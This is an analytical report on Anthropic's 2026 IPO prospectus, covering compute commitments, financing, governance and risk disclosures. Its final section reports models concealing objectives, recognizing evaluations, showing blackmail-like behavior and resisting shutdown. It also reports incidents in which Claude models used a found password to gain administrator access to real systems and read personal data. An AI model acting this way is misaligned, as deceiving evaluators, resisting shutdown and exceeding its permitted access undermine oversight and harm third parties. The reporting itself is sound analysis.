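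Revaluations also made up $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. By the end of September the loss for the year had reached $104.0 billion, while operating cash flow had risen to $6.6 billion. The revaluation charges should shrink as notes convert into shares, and Mowshowitz argued that the notes behind the first-half loss had in effect already converted. Amazon is a partial exception because it still holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans that could not convert without raising its stake above an agreed limit of 12%.

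The operating result and the cash flow are better guides than the net loss to whether the business covers its costs. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which was 15% in the third quarter. This margin excludes share-based pay and the donation charge, which makes the company look more profitable than it is, since employees would presumably want more cash if they received no shares.

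### The commitments

While Anthropic was private, outsiders had to piece together its obligations from announcements and its partners' borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identified nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the $50 billion American building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025. A year later, the company's own total for its obligations was eighteen times that amount, though it measures promised payments rather than debt.

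The first detailed figures came from a draft Anthropic prospectus that The Wall Street Journal described on October 20. According to *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026), the draft listed about $450 billion of cloud contracts and more than $160 billion of chip leases, with up to $150 billion more under negotiation. Together these made up the headline figure of $750 billion, a fifth of which came from contracts that Anthropic had not yet signed.

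The public filing six days later had larger figures for some suppliers. Microsoft's contract rose from $31 billion to $44.9 billion, and Google's from $111 billion to $114.5 billion. Anthropic now also said it had committed to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of additional capacity on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Given its size, this was probably the deal listed in the draft as under negotiation.

Because Anthropic had left the total blank, reporters calculated their own. Fortune alone published several totals within two days. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added the later TPU purchases to $417 billion of other contracts. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) used $441 billion. Mowshowitz and Parekh both estimated roughly $800 billion. These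 totals differ mainly in which contracts they include, so the spread is a poor measure of how uncertain the bill is.

On November 2 Anthropic filled in the amount it had left blank, reporting $895.4 billion in commitments. The November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing and related infrastructure.

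Some of the contracts bind Anthropic much more tightly than others. Zinner sets out the main terms, as does *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall; it can leave only after a serious breach by Google |
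| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same as Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Anthropic can leave after a breach, or cancel capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom (Google TPU systems) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Signed leases |
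| Nscale and Lambda (Nvidia chips) | Up to $86 billion, in the draft | Several years | A maximum; Anthropic can leave one $45 billion deal under a condition tied to a project in West Virginia |
| Google and others (further TPU capacity) | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, price and conditions for deployment |

The minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the November 2 total. Anthropic owes that money whether or not it uses the capacity, although payments start only as the suppliers deliver it.

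The SpaceX figure is a much less firm commitment. Anthropic has expanded the arrangement since May and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December 2026. The initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onward (seven months at the full rate), less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion ceiling.

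The further TPU purchases are an estimate, and Anthropic leaves them out of its table of contractual commitments. If the $900.9 billion total also excludes them, adding them would bring it above $1 trillion. The SEC no longer requires such a table, so some of this clarity comes from Anthropic's choice to provide one. Even with the table, investors cannot fully separate what Anthropic must pay regardless of use from what it could avoid paying by canceling.

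Anthropic's payments will be highest before 2031. According to the November 10 figures, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027 and another $380.9 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year for that second period. Anthropic expects to incur nearly all of the remaining $449 billion between 2031 and 2045, or about $30 billion a year. Some of the power contracts behind these later costs run for twenty years, four times as long as the chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic could still be paying for electricity and buildings long after it has replaced the first chips.

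Very little of this was on Anthropic's balance sheet when it filed. By June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun and so did not yet count as liabilities. In the six months to June 30, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, while SpaceX's AI segment, which buys its own chips, spent about $23.5 billion on long-lived assets. A reader who compared only capital expenditure would badly underestimate Anthropic's use of compute.

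### Suppliers that also lend

Several of the companies Anthropic pays for compute also finance it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement and has offered up to $20 billion more through 2030. Amazon bought about $5 billion and has offered up to $15 billion more in installments, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity.

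Broadcom has offered up to $42 billion to cover the rent on chips that it leases to Anthropic. The terms are in contracts attached to the S-1 as exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that the 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. If it compounds yearly, each $10 billion of rent that Anthropic postpones for five years becomes a debt of $15.4 billion. The arrangement saves Anthropic cash in the early years but makes the chips considerably more expensive.

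Google can delay part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic told investors that it had historically exceeded those targets. But this money is least dependable when sales are weak, which is when Anthropic would most need it.

These relationships also affect Anthropic's access to chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with Claude, and Anthropic warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". According to Parekh's account of the draft, Anthropic had already sought more capacity than its big cloud partners would provide. Partly for this reason, it has begun a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners secure the land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside. Forlini put the rent at $125.2 billion over five years before interest. Some of that may overlap with the Broadcom leases, so adding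 the two figures could count some rent twice.

### What happens if growth halves

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. The $70.7 billion due in the following twelve months is slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. This comparison overstates the burden if sales keep growing, but it also leaves out salaries and other costs.

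The table below applies four growth rates to the twelve months from October 2026 to September 2027. The first continues the third quarter's 47% quarterly growth. The second halves it to 23% and holds it there. The third also starts at 23%, but growth then halves every quarter, to 12%, 6% and 3%.

| Quarterly growth | Revenue over the year | Share taken by commitments due | Annual rate of revenue in the last quarter |
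|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 47% | $194 billion | 37% | $314 billion |
| Halves once, to 23% | $118 billion | 60% | $157 billion |
| Halves every quarter | $94 billion | 75% | $102 billion |
| Stops | $68 billion | 104% | $68 billion |

Anthropic's other operating expenses, excluding the donation charge, were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $23 billion a year at that rate. If revenue growth halves once and then holds steady, revenue covers both these expenses and the commitments with about $24 billion to spare. If growth halves every quarter, the company roughly breaks even. If growth stops, Anthropic is about $26 billion short.

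The company could pay for such a year out of savings. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit. It then sold shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed at 1.127 billion shares, made up of the original 980 million and 147 million more that the underwriters had exercised their option to buy. At $83 each, that is $93.5 billion before fees. A separate private share sale, planned at $26 billion, also closed.

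The years after September 2027 are harder to fund, because Anthropic's computing commitments then average about $117 billion a year. If growth had halved every quarter, annual revenue would be $102 billion, which would not cover computing alone. If growth had halved only once, annual revenue would start that period at $157 billion, leaving about $40 billion for everything else. Whether Anthropic can pay its later bills from sales or must raise more money therefore depends on a modest difference in growth during 2027.

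This calculation could be too high or too low. Anthropic could cancel the SpaceX contracts, and late construction would postpone some payments. But delays could also force Anthropic back into the expensive short-term market, and the further TPU purchases would raise its costs from 2028.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more with its suppliers than its customers have committed to spend with it. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage fees, and many customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice. Contracted revenue still to come was $13.8 billion at the end of September, about 1.5% of what Anthropic had promised to spend. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic also estimated that 5–7% of revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over the nine months, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial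 terms. Stricter enforcement could reduce that revenue.

In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a developer has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, meaning one that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This is cautious if the forecasts are sound, but investors cannot judge how cautious without knowing the growth rate the scenario assumes. Amodei also made these remarks before Anthropic signed its 2026 contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

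### The Hong Kong prospectuses

Zhipu and MiniMax are far smaller than Anthropic, but their prospectuses were more specific about how much of their research spending went to computing. Zhipu reported that computing service fees made up about 1.55 billion yuan, or roughly 70%, of its research and development expenses for 2024. In the first half of 2025, these fees were about 1.15 billion yuan, or about six times Zhipu's revenue. Anthropic's total computing bill in the same period was about twice its revenue.

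MiniMax reported its training costs separately. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent about $142 million on cloud computing for training, which was nearly 80% of its research and development expenses and about 2.7 times its revenue. Outsiders can track the ratio of training costs to revenue over time to see whether training is becoming more affordable for the company. Anthropic divides its compute between research and serving customers, which is less precise because training is only one part of research compute.

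No Hong Kong rule required Zhipu or MiniMax to publish a figure for compute. Both used international accounting standards, which require a company that groups its expenses by purpose, such as research or marketing, to give more information about what it spent the money on. The standards list depreciation and staff costs as examples, and they require separate disclosure of material expenses, so a payment that makes up most of a research budget is difficult to leave out. But the companies chose the labels, and MiniMax went beyond what the standards spell out by reporting training separately. A competitor in Hong Kong could probably comply by reporting a single line for "cloud services".

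MiniMax also reported a paper loss like Anthropic's, but smaller. It lost $512 million in those nine months, or about $186 million on an adjusted basis. Most of the difference came from revaluing investors' preferred shares, which counted as a liability under the accounting rules.

### What an outsider still cannot work out

None of the three companies' figures show the cost of training a particular model. Anthropic's figures give only a loose upper limit. If about $6.5 billion of compute went on research in the first half of 2026, no single training run could have cost more than that within those six months. The cost was presumably much lower, because the same sum paid for several models and all the experiments around them. A run can also extend across two reporting periods, so the limit may not cover its full cost. Public estimates of training costs therefore still rest on assumptions about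 chips, running time and price.

Anthropic also does not disclose the cost of serving each model. Its cost of revenue combines small, cheap models with large, expensive ones, so investors cannot tell whether the most capable models earn more than the others or are subsidized by them. Investors also cannot reliably work out the price of an hour of computing from the supplier totals, because the contracts cover different chips, electricity and services.

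Neither the research total nor the split between research and customers shows how much compute goes to safety. A company that tells investors safety is central to its purpose could devote 1% or 20% of its research compute to safety and report the same accounts. Safety research would be hard to separate from other research, because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may improve both safety and sales. Anthropic could still publish a figure using its own definition, as MiniMax did for training, and readers could at least follow it from year to year.

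## What Anthropic's prospectus reveals about who controls the company

Amazon and Google sell Anthropic much of its compute and together own 28% of the company, but neither can vote on ordinary shareholder matters. Anthropic's seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares, hold most of the power. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic called this a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

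### Five classes of shares

An ordinary share combines a claim on profits with a vote, but Anthropic has largely separated the two. In the table below, "general vote" means the vote on matters put to shareholders as a whole.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
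| N | Mostly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The public could buy only Class A shares in the offering. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports Anthropic's warning that these shareholders' votes will generally not affect the result. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly 10% of the company.

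Class N shares give business partners part of the profits but no say in running the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the offering. Amazon's stake is above the 12% limit on converting some of its loans, probably because the two percentages use different share counts. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, bought all the shares in the private sale, $26 billion of Class N. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares.

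A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the market, the buyers would gain votes. This would dilute the voting power of other Class A holders but not that of the founders, whose percentage of the vote is fixed.

The Founder LLC, a limited liability company, owns the Class F share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven founders gave away 98%, they would together own about 34 million shares, or 0.2% of the company, and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. Musk would need about 23% of SpaceX's stock to cast a majority of that company's votes. Founders can sometimes also keep the votes of shares they give away. Rijo found in the prospectus exhibits that Dario Amodei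 votes the shares of two charities.

### Electing a director

The general vote fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the founders can choose all three with the Class F share alone. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the share's votes. If there is no majority, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public can decide the result. For example, a candidate who received 60% of the Class A votes would also receive 60% of the Class F votes.

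The trust fills the other four seats, and public shareholders have no vote on them. But Zinner notes that one of the four requires an additional approval, so anyone able to withhold it could limit the trust to three directors, one short of a majority.

An empty seat matters for the same reason. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board as it stood on October 7, before the listing:

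- The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant.
- Holders of common shares had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.
- Investors holding preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

A board of six directors can split three to three, and the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie. If that rule still applies after the listing, the trust's directors can outvote the others only when all four of the trust's seats are filled.

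The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing a trustee. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, which exempts it from Nasdaq's rule on independent nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She will therefore hear about new trustees in advance, but the notice requirement doesn't let her block them.

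### Removing the chief executive

In a Delaware company, the board usually appoints and dismisses the chief executive without a shareholder vote. It decides by a majority of the directors present, unless the charter or bylaws set a different rule. If all seven directors attended, dismissing Dario Amodei would take four votes, so the trust's four directors could do it on their own.

If one of those four refused, the other three would need a vote from a director the founders can replace. In October, Amodei and his sister were two of the three directors outside the trust's group. If one trust seat were empty and the remaining directors split evenly, Amodei could break the tie in his own favor, unless the charter bars him from breaking ties in votes about his own job.

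The trustees cannot remove the chief executive themselves, but they can replace the directors they elected with others who are willing to do so. At SpaceX, by contrast, only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk, and he holds most of them.

Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would not remove him from the board, because his seat is filled by the general vote, in which the founders have a majority. The founders could also try to overrule the trust with the employees' support, a power discussed below. A dismissal would therefore probably last only if enough employees accepted it.

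OpenAI's experience suggests that they might not. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and reinstated him four days later under pressure from employees and investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). They had no formal vote, so their power came from that threat. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have Class E shares.

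### Changing or abolishing the trust's powers

In Delaware, changing the rights of a share class ordinarily requires amending the company's charter. The board must adopt the amendment, and then holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. If the amendment would weaken a class's special rights, that class normally votes on it separately as well.

At Anthropic, the trust could block such an amendment through its directors or through the Class T share. The founders could block it too, because Class A's 49.9% is not a majority. An ordinary amendment that weakens the trust therefore needs the consent of both the trust and the founders, and public shareholders generally can't pass or block it.

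When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it also mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It said the required majorities would increase as the trust gained power, but did not give the percentages. A 2024 post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, describes copies of the charter that its author obtained from the State of Delaware. The copies contained voting thresholds, but the author remained concerned that shareholders could make the trust powerless.

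By October 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found no clause in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' powers. That agreement was not public, and the trust had no duty to file it.

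Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This is the filing's most important new information about the trust. Before the listing, shareholders in general, including outside investors, could overrule it. That power now appears to depend on the founders, through Class F, and the employees, presumably through Class E.

The founders cannot use this power alone, so the trust's security depends on how many employees would have to side with them. If they needed only a bare majority of employee votes, a popular chief executive could probably win that within weeks. If they needed 85%, a little over 15% of employee votes could block them.

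### What the public knew before the filing

Before the filing, anyone could learn the outline of the structure by requesting the charter from Delaware. The trust's right to elect four directors dates from February 2026, and the press had reported it. But Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German four days before the filing, still described the trust as opaque.

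Reports of the founders' extra votes appeared only months before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the plan, who said it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. In September Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) compared it to the one at Palantir, a software company whose founders also have special voting rights.

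The prospectus also disclosed the rules that apply if the founders deadlock or leave, and how trustees are chosen. Describing these arrangements in a prospectus carries more legal risk than describing them vaguely on a website, because the company and its directors can be liable under Section 11 if the prospectus is materially misleading.

### What happens as the founders leave

The Class F share ends only if the number of founders in the LLC stays below three for 90 days. Four founders could therefore leave without giving public shareholders any more power.

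Each departure would concentrate power among the founders who stay. Assuming each founder has an equal say, a majority takes four founders when there are seven members, but only two when there are three. If both Amodeis were among the last three, they could together direct 50.1% of the general vote.

Once the Class F share ends, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The board will then be split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. An investor who bought every Class A share might need three years to fill all three seats, and the trust would still choose four directors.

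Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The company also prepared for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. The charter would still require directors to follow its public benefit provisions, although these leave them wide discretion.

### Does the structure protect the mission or the founders?

Anthropic's explanation is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as KSL quotes from the filing. If a board delayed a profitable model because it failed a safety test, angry shareholders at most listed companies could vote the directors out or support a hostile buyer. Anthropic's shareholders could do neither without the support of the founders or the trust.

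The trustees also have less reason than most directors to favor profit, because they hold no equity and a higher share price does not make them richer. Anthropic (2026) stressed their independence when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined them. *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, written by legal scholars and published by Bloomberg Government, took a favorable view of the trust for a related reason, which is that it exists to govern a company with a social mission. The article contrasted this with OpenAI, where the business can pass its surplus to a nonprofit parent that funds charitable work.

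But shareholders' votes are not the only market pressure on directors. If they delayed a model, they would also have to consider Anthropic's computing bills and Google's right to delay funding if revenue falls short. A supplier with no votes could have more influence over a release than a pension fund with many votes, though Zinner cautions that such contractual rights do not show that suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic.

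The timing of the founders' share, Class F, supports the less flattering reading. When Anthropic created it, the trust already had the right to elect four of the seven directors. That majority would have been enough if the only aim had been to stop public shareholders from taking over the board. Class F lets the founders choose the other three directors and defeat any proposal put to the general vote. It could still serve the mission as a second defense, for instance if the trustees chose poor directors, but it protects the founders in either case.

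Outside investors lost influence in the process. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one director. Earlier versions of the charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve decisions on an unpublished list. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so the trust's four directors could not have approved those decisions alone. Anthropic had dropped this rule from the charter by October.

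Founder control is now common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures suggest that founder control need not hurt investors, but they don't show that it causes higher returns, because founders can most easily insist on extra votes when investors are already eager to buy. Share returns also don't measure whether a company kept its promises on safety.

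Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2017) argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that the case for founder control weakens with time. Founders' skills can become outdated, and founders who sell shares bear less of the losses from their own mistakes. Anthropic's Class F share has no fixed end date, and the founders' pledges will shrink their stakes. But a smaller stake has an advantage for AI safety, because a founder with fewer shares also gains less from releasing a profitable but dangerous model.

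In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast about the prospectus, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discusses what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that promises to serve groups other than shareholders rarely change what directors do, because directors' pay and jobs still give them reason to put shareholders first.

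That argument applies differently to different people at Anthropic. The trustees have no shares to protect. The founders do not have to fear a shareholder revolt, but each held Class A stock worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Employees often hold shares too, and the founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust. If the trustees tried to stop a valuable release, many of the people who could help overrule them would lose money from the delay.

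Jesse Fried, also of Harvard Law School, has the opposite worry, that people appointed to guard a mission may be too hard to remove. His example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it left the company's social mission to an independent board. Fried told Fortune, months before Anthropic's public filing, that the board could do as it liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict". After the board opposed sales in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever.

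An override addresses Fried's concern only by weakening the trust. Anthropic's override also does little for public investors, who cannot start the process and must rely on founders and employees to act for them.

The trust is also weak in AI safety expertise. Anthropic told investors that the trust is meant to include people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October, one of its five positions was vacant. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization, and the other trustees were Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment days before the filing. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz judged that the trust looked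 like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Trustees can replace a director without being AI researchers, but they would probably have to rely on advisers or on Anthropic itself to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

On balance, the structure protects Anthropic strongly against shareholders' votes but much less against its need for money. The founders have the more secure position for now. The trust could still dismiss the chief executive, which no one at SpaceX could do against Musk's wishes. To do so, the trust would need a full set of directors willing to act together and employees willing to accept the result.

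### Reporting on the public benefit, and enforcing it

Law professor Anat Alon-Beck said Anthropic's model raises the question of who has the authority and accountability to settle conflicts between its mission and its profits (Case Western Reserve University, *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Anthropic’s new ad*, 2026). Delaware law gives that authority to the directors.

Anthropic's charter now defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter instead referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Both versions are too broad to determine whether the company should release a particular model.

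The statement that Delaware requires at least every two years has to cover four things:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit
- the standards it uses to measure progress
- facts about the company's performance against those standards
- an assessment of how well the company has done.

The board chooses the objectives and the standards, so a company can pick ones that are easy to meet. Unless its charter or bylaws require otherwise, the company has to give the statement only to its shareholders. It also doesn't have to make the annual public tax filings in which American nonprofits describe their missions and finances.

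Anthropic has gone further than the law requires. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), it promised to publish a report every year and included a commentary by the trust. The report assesses progress toward five goals, the first being that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. Most of her examples concern the benefits of using Claude, such as helping health workers respond to Ebola and finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in software. These examples are relevant to the company's purpose, but they don't show how it balances that purpose against profit. A list of decisions in which Anthropic gave up revenue for safety, with an estimate of the cost, would be better evidence.

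Anthropic's listing has allowed far more investors to sue over how its directors balance profit against the public benefit. At a private company, shareholders who bring such a suit must together own at least 2% of the shares. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, that stake was worth about $19 billion. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At the closing price of $88.91 on November 20, about 22,500 shares would have met the threshold.

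The trust probably cannot bring such a case, because its one Class T share is far less than 2% of the total and has no market price. Its practical remedy is to replace directors. Amazon and Google could sue despite having no votes, because the threshold depends on ownership.

Anyone who sued the directors would find it hard to win. Directors meet their duty if a decision is informed, free of personal conflicts and one that at least some people of sound judgment would accept. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. This rule would therefore protect a board well against shareholders who objected to the lost profit if it delayed a model for safety reasons, and it would usually also protect a board that released the same model early.

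## What Anthropic told investors about catastrophic risk

The trust and the board can stop a dangerous model only if they know it is dangerous, and Anthropic told investors that its ability to detect danger may decline. That warning is one of many in the filing, where risk factors fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it listed (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Many of those pages cover ordinary business dangers, such as losing key staff, so length is a poor measure of how much Anthropic disclosed about catastrophic risk.

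### Warnings about the models

In its broadest warning, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic says that people "both within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponize such systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy.

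The sentence attributes the concern to unnamed people and gives no probability, but Anthropic's leaders have given estimates elsewhere. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, as putting it above 10% within the next decade, although he considers the risk from current models low.

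The more specific warnings concern misalignment, meaning that a model's goals or behavior depart from what its developers intended. Anthropic told investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could therefore "undermine that work", plant weaknesses in the company's systems or in the training of future models, or escape its intended controls. Unlike an ordinary product defect, a flaw in one model could pass to its successor through the code that trains it, and the same model would have done some of the research meant to catch the flaw. Mills adds that Anthropic expects the pace of autonomous work to make human review harder.

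Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". One reason, according to a September draft of the prospectus described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), is that models may recognize when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in actual use. The draft also warned that unexpected capabilities may become apparent only after a model is in use and has caused a serious incident.

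Competition makes these problems harder to solve. Anthropic warned that its models' capabilities might advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures. But it also told investors that new models drive its revenue and, according to Mowshowitz, that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or using its AI systems to help build better ones. Investors are therefore backing a plan that depends on one of the main hazards in the risk factors.

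In the September draft, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear, but did not say how much it spends on it. The company had reported elsewhere that month that safety used about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July. Research compute cost roughly $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, so the same share would come to about $390 million, although a single week is weak evidence for six months.

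In another unusual warning, Anthropic wrote that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose an accident caused $3 trillion of damage and Anthropic could pay $500 billion from its assets and insurance. Victims and governments would bear the other $2.5 trillion, which would not affect shareholders because their shares would already be worthless. A disclosure system built around investors' losses therefore gives a company little reason to describe the harm it could not pay for.

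### The political cost of its safety positions

The risk Anthropic described most concretely came from refusing a customer. Nolan recounts that in February 2026 President Trump announced a ban on federal use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, then designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

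Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely ruled for the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases, choose other suppliers or demand extra contractual protection.

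Nolan lists possible nationalization as another political risk, and Amodei's reputation as a separate risk. Amodei said in a public reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had supported California's frontier AI law when doing so was "politically perilous" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Investors can track this risk through court rulings and lost contracts, but they have no comparable way to track the risk that a model will deceive its developers.

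### Incidents that had already happened

Anthropic wrote several disclosures in the past or present tense, which avoids the legal problem of presenting a past event as a mere possibility. It said that people or models "have been" able to circumvent its safeguards, and that its own models have shown behavior resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. It also said that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

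The most detailed disclosure concerns cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that four Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during the tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read a person's personal information.

These appear to be the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them on July 30. That search missed the fourth, a January incident involving an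 early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

A company can disclose in its prospectus only the incidents it has detected. Anthropic found one of its own only after about seven months, while preparing for an outside review.

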